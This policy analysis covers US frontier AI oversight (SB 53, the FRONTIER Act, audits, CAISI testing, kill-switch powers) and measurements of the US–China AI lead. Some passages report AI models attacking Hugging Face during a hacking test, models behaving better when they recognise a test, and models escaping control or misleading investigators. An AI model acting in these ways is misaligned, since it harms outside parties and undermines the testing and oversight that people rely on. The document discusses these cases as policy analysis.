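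Companies also write the rules they must follow. The law may therefore reward vagueness, because a developer can be fined for skipping a particular test it promised to run before every release but risks very little if it promised only "appropriate evaluation". Developers must publish and justify changes to their frameworks, which makes it harder to weaken one unnoticed but doesn't fix one that was vague from the start. New York's office could do more, because it can add reporting requirements without a new law.

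Disclosure could supply evidence for later laws even if it changes little at first. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident is a serious fault because it limits that evidence. Ziosi writes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Legislators could partly achieve this by adding unauthorised access to outside systems to the definition, whether or not anyone was hurt.

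According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI has promised stronger monitoring of its own models since the attack, so the rule would mostly add to its competitors' duties. It would also make developers more likely to notice the next break-in before the victim does.

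## Audits, government testing and the power to stop a release

Under the California and New York laws, a developer writes its own safety rules and reports on how it follows them. Other proposals would require outside checks, and a few would let the government block a model's release. Only the power to block a release can directly shorten American developers' lead by months.

### Auditing a company and testing a model

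An audit examines a company's conduct, through its records and staff, while a test examines the model itself.

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons and to let no more than 10 employees copy model weights. An auditor could discover that 40 employees can copy them, and could confirm that the developer ran the promised test. But if the test was poor, nobody could learn from it whether the model is dangerous. An evaluator with a better test might find out, but testing the model wouldn't show how many employees can copy its weights.

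Audits also differ in depth. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass easily. An adequacy audit checks whether the plan is good enough, which requires someone to decide how much danger is acceptable.

### How a test for dangerous abilities works

Evaluators usually start with a particular danger and decide what a model would have to be able to do to pose it. For cyberattacks, that might be breaking into a well-defended network without human help. They then test the model on parts of that ability, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it, and moving between computers in an isolated practice network. A realistic trial of a biological weapon would be too dangerous, so they use expert-written questions or harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills.

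Testers run each task many times, give the model the tools a determined attacker would have, and compare its results with those of human experts or earlier models. They often ask for a version without its usual refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They also attack the safeguards on the version the company plans to release, to see how easily a user could get around them.

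A test is better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 20 attempts on average, a test of 20 attempts will miss the ability about 36% of the time, while a real attacker can try thousands of times. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, says of the models that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

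The government already does some of this work. In August 2024, Anthropic signed a testing agreement with the body now called CAISI, which signed a similar one with OpenAI. Both agreements cover major new models before and after release. CAISI staff test the models and tell the company what they find, but the company decides what to change and whether to release the model. Anthropic also submits its models to Britain's AI Security Institute.

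An executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary arrangement, under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or approvals. OpenAI proposed a stronger plan the same month. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the plan would make CAISI's tests mandatory but would not let the government block a model that did badly on them.

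### How the federal bills are related

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license private verifiers to audit developers twice a year (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that overriding so many state laws would make it harmful on balance.

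On 23 July the two members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It would override fewer state laws than the June draft and put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing verifiers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

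Trahan then began to revise it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she published a summary of her changes on 19 November, without the text of a new bill. The changes would let states keep stricter laws, and would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

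Three other proposals are separate from this line of bills:

- The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November, would require government tests before release.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.
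- Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill based on its June framework.

None of these is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that it hasn't passed by then.

### Who checks, and against what standard

The table compares the main federal and voluntary schemes.

| Scheme | Who checks | Access | Standard | After a failure |
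|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's voluntary tests | Government evaluators | Models the company submits | No required pass mark | The company decides |
| White House accord | Internal and outside auditors | Up to the company | None with legal force | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Much like an employee's | None with legal force | They can report it |
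| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Outside auditor | Records, staff and systems | The developer's own framework | Published report, possible fine |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Private body with a federal licence | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Recommended fixes; referral if danger is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | The model, its training and test information, and release plans | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | Release generally waits for fixes |
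| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regular reviews of the developer and its models | Specified catastrophic risks | Commerce can ask a judge to halt the model |

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but violating it would not be illegal. AP reports that he has encouraged "self-policing".

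Amodei has promised to host embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could reveal more than an occasional audit would, because someone who works in the company every day can hear about a problem that nobody has written down. But the company can end the arrangement, and the evaluators may be reluctant to embarrass people they work alongside.

Illinois requires independent third-party audits, which legislators in California and New York dropped. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes this requirement as the main feature that distinguishes the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315. The law is an exception to CSIS's finding that modest state measures close to existing industry practice passed while the most ambitious ones failed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace the Illinois requirement with federal audits.

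California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence in court if its model injured someone. A developer that failed certification would lose that defence but could still release the model. Another California bill, Assembly Bill 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would have the state take reports of their misconduct.

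The FRONTIER Act would require "large" developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had substantially followed their published frameworks. A developer is large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Unlike California's law, the bill would direct an official to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't pass by promising almost nothing.

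The licensed verifiers would examine only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, including for models it used only internally, and report at least every six months. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this design because it leaves technical standards out of the statute. Verifiers could update their methods without waiting for Congress, which addresses the concern that a test written into law would soon be obsolete.

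Verifiers would apply a less reassuring standard, because the bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model would pass, though many people would find a 1% chance of such a disaster intolerable. Verifiers would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and the best information about the benefits would often come from the developer.

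The bill also does not directly require a developer to carry out the fixes a verifier recommends, though later regulations might require corrective action. The developer must explain within 14 days what it has done or will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation.

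### Where modest measures end

CAISI's voluntary tests, the White House accord, embedded evaluators and ordinary audits provide information that may lead a company to postpone a release, but they give nobody the power to make it wait. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory tests would work the same way if companies did not have to wait for the results before releasing a model.

The American AI Security Act would require a developer to give the NSA access before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified one. The review could take 30 days and be extended once by another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, so a recommendation it couldn't meet would amount to a ban. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

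Most of the FRONTIER Act is only about providing information, but its emergency section contains one of the strongest powers in any of these bills. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the release, internal use or even development of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could be imprisoned for up to 10 years. Trahan says, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the bill protects the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". That may be true of its yearly audits, but an order to stop developing a model would slow innovation by design.

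Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than Amodei implied in June with his comparison to aeroplanes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Automated research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list, would not be enough by itself.

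A new aeroplane needs prior approval, but Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model unless officials found a reason to stop it. This difference matters for the US lead because prior approval can delay every new model, including safe ones, while an emergency power delays only the models that officials act against.

The AI Kill Switch Act also applies only after something has gone wrong. Companies would have to be able to shut down their systems and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the best-known recent example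 of the danger it addresses. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power avoids this gap by covering internal use and development.

### Whether there are enough independent auditors

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that no independent private market for auditing frontier models exists yet, so the government should audit them first and gradually hand over work to private auditors. Gottheimer says that outside testers cannot replace government reviews because they lack security clearances. A tester without access to classified information about a foreign weapons programme would struggle to judge how much a model could help that programme.

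One reply is that the law would need only a few verifiers, because perhaps fewer than ten American companies would count as very large developers. The FRONTIER Act lets verifiers hire specialists, and it delays the duty to use a verifier until a year after the first one with spare capacity gets its licence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers.

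Waiting for a market of verifiers to develop would delay audits. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. If they licensed the first verifier that October, developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until 2029. The proposal to begin with government evaluators is therefore persuasive, as long as the government can hire them.

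A second objection is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. An AI auditor who hoped for another contract might be similarly lenient.

The FRONTIER Act says a developer may not use a yearly auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Under the Act, verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence. They would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate a more favourable report first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

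These rules would help, but a developer could still look for the most lenient verifier. Congress could prevent this by having officials assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. The shortage of verifiers also weakens the threat of losing a licence. If only two firms could do the work, an official would hesitate to close one of them. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. That may attract new firms, but it gives verifiers less reason to be careful.

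### Whether officials would abuse the power to block

A government that can stop a model can use that power selectively, depending on whether it likes the company's owner. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and the FRONTIER Act has many. The Secretary would have to state the grounds for each order in writing, tell Congress within three days, and lift the order once the danger had passed. A temporary order would expire after at most 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

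Companies have the least protection at the start of a suspension. Suppose the Secretary suspends a model because its maker has criticised the president. The company can ask for a hearing the next day, but the Secretary, who issued the order, also decides the outcome and may take 30 days. The order can then last up to another week. The suspension could therefore run for 38 days before it lapsed or the Secretary made it final. The bill lets courts review the order only once it is final. The company could immediately argue that the law itself was unconstitutional, but it's unclear whether a complaint of political revenge would qualify.

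The bill also loosely defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A small chance of a disaster next year is arguably a risk that is present today. On that reading, the Secretary could use the emergency power against many frontier models even when nothing urgent had happened. Congress could fix this by requiring that the harm itself be likely soon.

Anthropic's draft avoids the problem of the first 38 days by requiring a judge's permission before any order takes effect. This protects better against abuse, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. But the government would have to explain a technical danger to a judge with no expertise in AI, perhaps while a model was copying itself to other computers. A compromise would let the Secretary act alone for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

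Court review does little to prevent favouritism, because the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to stop a dangerous model but does not require it. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The allegation is unproven, but an official with such interests could help a company by ignoring a verifier's warning. Requiring the Secretary to explain to Congress any refusal to act would make this harder.

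The bill might also reduce the risk of arbitrary action, because nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The government has already used export controls to make Anthropic suspend models, so without a blocking law it might still block models under other laws with fewer safeguards.

### CAISI's small budget

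Government testing would avoid relying on auditors who depend on developers for income, but only if the government can afford good evaluators. IFP asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend that much about every 68 minutes in 2026. CAISI also has to compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

Khan points out that the value of OpenAI's plan depends on CAISI's capacity. OpenAI would give up little by supporting mandatory tests if the agency were too small to run thorough ones. Anthropic also wants more money for government testing, and both companies would benefit if taxpayers funded work that customers took as evidence of their models' safety.

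Developers could pay instead. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend the fee to testing. Congress would then have to stop developers from using their payments to influence the results.

If companies had to wait for an underfunded agency's approval with no time limit, staff shortages would delay American models for reasons unrelated to their safety. The American AI Security Act prevents this by letting a company release its model if the NSA misses the deadline. But under that rule, Congress could end mandatory testing without repealing the law, by cutting off funding for the testers.

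## How large the American lead is and how long it lasts

Estimates of the American lead from 2026 range from three to nine months, mainly because they compare different models on different tests. A two-month delay would use up most of a three-month lead, but less than a quarter of a nine-month one.

The most careful measurements come from the research group Epoch AI and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. In May, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights stay private, and its *Open-weight models* lists later results. UK AISI tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring, and Zhipu's next model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

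| Source | Models tested | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | General | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

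### How testers turn scores into months

Epoch, which combines the results of many tests into one index, estimates that the best open-weight model lagged closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from randomly resampled results. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

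The size of the lag also depends on which model's release one counts from. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Kimi came out eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's method counts from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a lag of five months. CAISI and UK AISI count from the release of an American model of similar ability, which tends to give a longer lag.

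CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates how able each model and how difficult each task must be to explain the results. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI reports a model's ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply its odds of solving a task by ten. A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times as good. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

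### Why the estimates differ

**Public and private tests.** DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it eight months behind. V4 Pro and most other recent models scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, so these tests can no longer show a gap. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers may end up in its training data.

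The post *How far behind are open models* compares trends on separate sets of public and private tests, and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers who reach a Chinese model through another company's servers may get a degraded version, which would overstate the gap. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

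CAISI is part of the US government, which might want to find Chinese models weak. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and British testers also found the Chinese models months behind.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and found it about level with American models released four months earlier. It also tested the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking.

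**Different abilities.** A day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* called the lead "gone". Kimi K3 had taken first place in front-end coding and had also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking of text answers.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, describes how the British and American testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

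Both findings can be right, since a model can be excellent at designing web pages and mediocre at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak hacking results. This is plausible because American models block many hacking requests, which leaves a model trained on their answers with few good examples to learn from. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous.

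In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese AI at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg compared DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on one benchmark, LiveBench, with Anthropic's 83.4. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test are rising. Eleven days later, Epoch published its estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in hacking.

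Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. This made little difference in its May data, because the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview. But Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. If they do, measurements of open models will increasingly overstate the American lead.

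All of these measurements use release dates, although a developer may have finished a model months earlier. Epoch notes that leading American companies do not always release their most capable models. If they hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than the measured one. A rule that only delayed American releases would shorten the measured lead without changing which models American developers have internally.

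### Whether the lead is growing

UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. Epoch's general measure of the gap rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that the gap might reach nine months if American companies prevented distillation.

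American developers have stayed ahead of China's, but their advantage in any particular ability has usually lasted about half a year, and the measurements don't show the lead steadily growing. UK AISI describes this period as time for network defenders to prepare. That time can run out quickly. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

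### The lead in compute

The American advantage in compute is much larger. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion. Nvidia also sells far more chips.

Anthropic's estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 is a forecast based on an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those from China's other chipmakers.

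The elevenfold American advantage in Anthropic's paper refers instead to the computing power available to each country. It comes from a study of what would happen if the United States strengthened its restrictions. Other estimates suggest that the advantage is already about that large. IFP puts it at roughly ten times, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode published as an article in late 2026, puts it at about 16 times. All these figures are rough because smugglers' sales go unreported.

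According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. It ends up with only 16 times as much because China obtains some of its computing power from America. If American companies make 50 units and Chinese companies make one, a ratio of 16 to one means that the United States has 48 units and China has three, two of them American. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' separate statement that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

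### How Chinese developers close the gap

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind the United States based on computing power alone, but it is about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Chinese developers make up the difference in several ways, and oversight of American developers would affect only some of them.

To distill a stronger model, developers send it millions of questions and train their own model on its answers and any reasoning it shows. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. IFP estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which according to 80,000 Hours is like giving Chinese developers four times as many chips. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted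 from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data.

The number of messages shows that copying is common, but it does not measure how much the copiers learned. The effects of American companies' defences may be better evidence. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers now hide more of their models' reasoning, which is reportedly causing problems for DeepSeek. If Chinese progress slows sharply while the supply of chips stays the same, distillation probably mattered a great deal.

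The disclosure laws in California and New York don't affect this kind of copying, because a safety plan can't be used to train a competitive model. A transparency rule that made companies show users a model's full reasoning would help copiers. A duty to report copying campaigns would make copying harder, since one developer could warn the others about the accounts and methods used. Anthropic and the House committee both want companies to share information about such threats.

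**Smuggled chips.** In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on advanced chips with those of an invented brand. Their network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. In a larger case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Chinese companies get even more American computing power by renting it. American export law covers the sale of chips but has not covered their remote use, so a company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

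Oversight of American developers would not affect either route. Governments would have to regulate the companies that sell chips and run data centres, for instance by making data centres check their customers' identities. Such enforcement can work. Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict its supply of chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. The US Commerce Department also recently tightened the rules on renting chips. According to Tom's Hardware, data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips. This single reported delay is some evidence, though weak, that rented chips had been important.

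**Published research and open weights.** Chinese developers can read American papers and download American open-weight models for free. The state disclosure laws don't add to this. A rule against releasing powerful open-weight models would deny China only a little help, because the strongest open-weight models are already Chinese. The United States could also lose customers under such a rule. The House committee complains that America has no open-weight model that can compete with China's on price and performance.

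**China's own innovation.** DeepSeek became famous for getting good results from few chips, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, though many of them work in the United States. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. She adds that leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have too few chips to let researchers try many ideas. Safety rules for American developers would have little effect on China's ability to innovate, and American immigration policy could have a much larger one.

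### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, whereas distillation transfers only some of them. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, and a spy steals a new American model in the week its developer finishes it. The American lead on that model would fall from seven months to almost nothing. China would still need chips to run the model, so export controls would limit how widely it could be used. But China could use even a modest number of copies to look for software flaws or help design its next model.

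Security requirements are therefore the clearest example of rules that protect the lead. A law could limit how many people may copy the weights, require the developer to keep them on isolated machines, and have outsiders try to steal them as a test. These precautions would slow researchers down a little. But if they delayed a developer by two weeks and prevented the theft in the example, they would save far more time than they took.

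The California and New York laws do much less. They require a large developer to describe its protections but set no minimum standard for them. Their incident-reporting rules cover the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to tell either state for that reason alone, even though the theft could erase much of the American lead that opponents of regulation want to protect.

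Badly designed oversight could make model weights easier to steal. If a law required developers to send copies of their weights to several auditors, a spy could target the auditor with the worst security. Evaluators can avoid this by working on the developer's own machines. Each evaluator is still one more person whom a foreign government could bribe or threaten, so the law should hold evaluators to the same security rules as the developer's employees.

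### Whether controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months

The figures above allow a rough check of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks possible. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, and multiplying the advantage by the same factor always adds the same number of months, then a fourfold change is worth about six and a half months. Distillation would be worth about that much to China if it is equivalent to having four times as many chips.

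| US advantage in compute | Lead if distillation continues | Lead if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 11 times | 5 months | 11 months |
| 16 times | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 50 times | 12 months | 18 months |
| 100 times | 15 months | 22 months |

By this calculation, the elevenfold advantage that Anthropic cites would produce a lead of slightly less than 12 months, even if distillation stopped completely. An 18-month lead would require an end to distillation and about a fiftyfold advantage, which means leaving China with little besides the chips it makes itself.

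The table rests on a crude assumption, and other estimates of how much compute adds to the lead would change the results by several months. The table also assumes perfect enforcement, though even the successful Malaysian permits left about a fifth of the trade in place. A lead of about a year seems achievable with determined enforcement, but a two-year lead would require nearly everything to go right.

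### Whether controls push China to make its own chips

Critics of export controls say that a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them, and there is some evidence for this. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes part of China's recent progress to researchers adapting their models to Chinese hardware, and therefore questions whether the controls are useful.

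China wants its own chip industry even when it can buy American chips. In January 2026, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its best chips, and Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect domestic chipmakers. Selling more chips would probably not have persuaded Beijing to give up on developing its own. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge", but doubted that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency.

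The objection that export controls help Huawei is stronger against a ban on finished chips than against limits on chipmaking equipment and memory. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei guaranteed customers, while limits on equipment and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. AI chips also need a very fast kind of memory, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use memory made in China. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, or on slower substitutes.

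These obstacles will probably last several years, which is long enough to matter if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects, but perhaps not on Ding's slower timetable.

Companies on both sides of this question have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the controls have failed and wants to sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. Those sales would also restore a market that Nvidia has lost. American AI companies would benefit from restricting sales to China, because they are short of chips. Amazon expects to have too little computing power to meet customer demand this year or next, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China will probably go to an American buyer.

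## What oversight costs in money and time

Rules can increase American developers' expenses, delay their work, or do both. A large developer can usually raise more money, but it can't recover a month in which its Chinese competitors kept working. Delays therefore matter more to the US lead than expenses do, although most published estimates cover only expenses.

### The price of testing

Wilson argued in 2024 that safety tests cost well under 1% as much as training. She compared about $235,000 for a high-quality set of tests before release with the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini model, which puts the tests at 0.12% of the training cost. The $235,000 leaves out audits, the staff who prepare reports, and the work of fixing and retesting a model that fails. But the $191 million also leaves out staff and the cost of running the model for customers, so the tests would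 be an even smaller share of everything Google spent.

Both figures are now out of date. A single training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and may cost $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Testing has become more expensive too, although Wilson expected rising training costs to make it relatively cheaper. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that bigger tests use more and more compute, and that models do so well on the old hacking tests that evaluators need harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that to build a harder test responsibly he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Three to five of these flaws would use up Wilson's whole budget.

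Investigating an incident can also be expensive. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). California's attorney general counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI, and investigating 80 at the same cost would take $32 million. That would be a noticeable addition to a training programme of a few hundred million dollars, but OpenAI could afford it. More reliable inquiries might cost more. METR's investigators used a model from the same family as the attackers to read the evidence, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

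### What compliance costs large and small developers

Cost estimates for particular laws are scarce and unreliable. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists the state's expenses, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, but provides little information about what developers spend.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read New York's bill and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $100 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $281,000. At $1,000 an hour, which an expensive law firm might charge, it comes to $2.8 million, or about 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which the law's heavier duties begin. Rinehart, who criticises the bill as bureaucratic, used a version that still required audits,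 so his estimate includes work on a duty that legislators later dropped. Chatbot estimates are also a poor substitute for asking companies what they spend.

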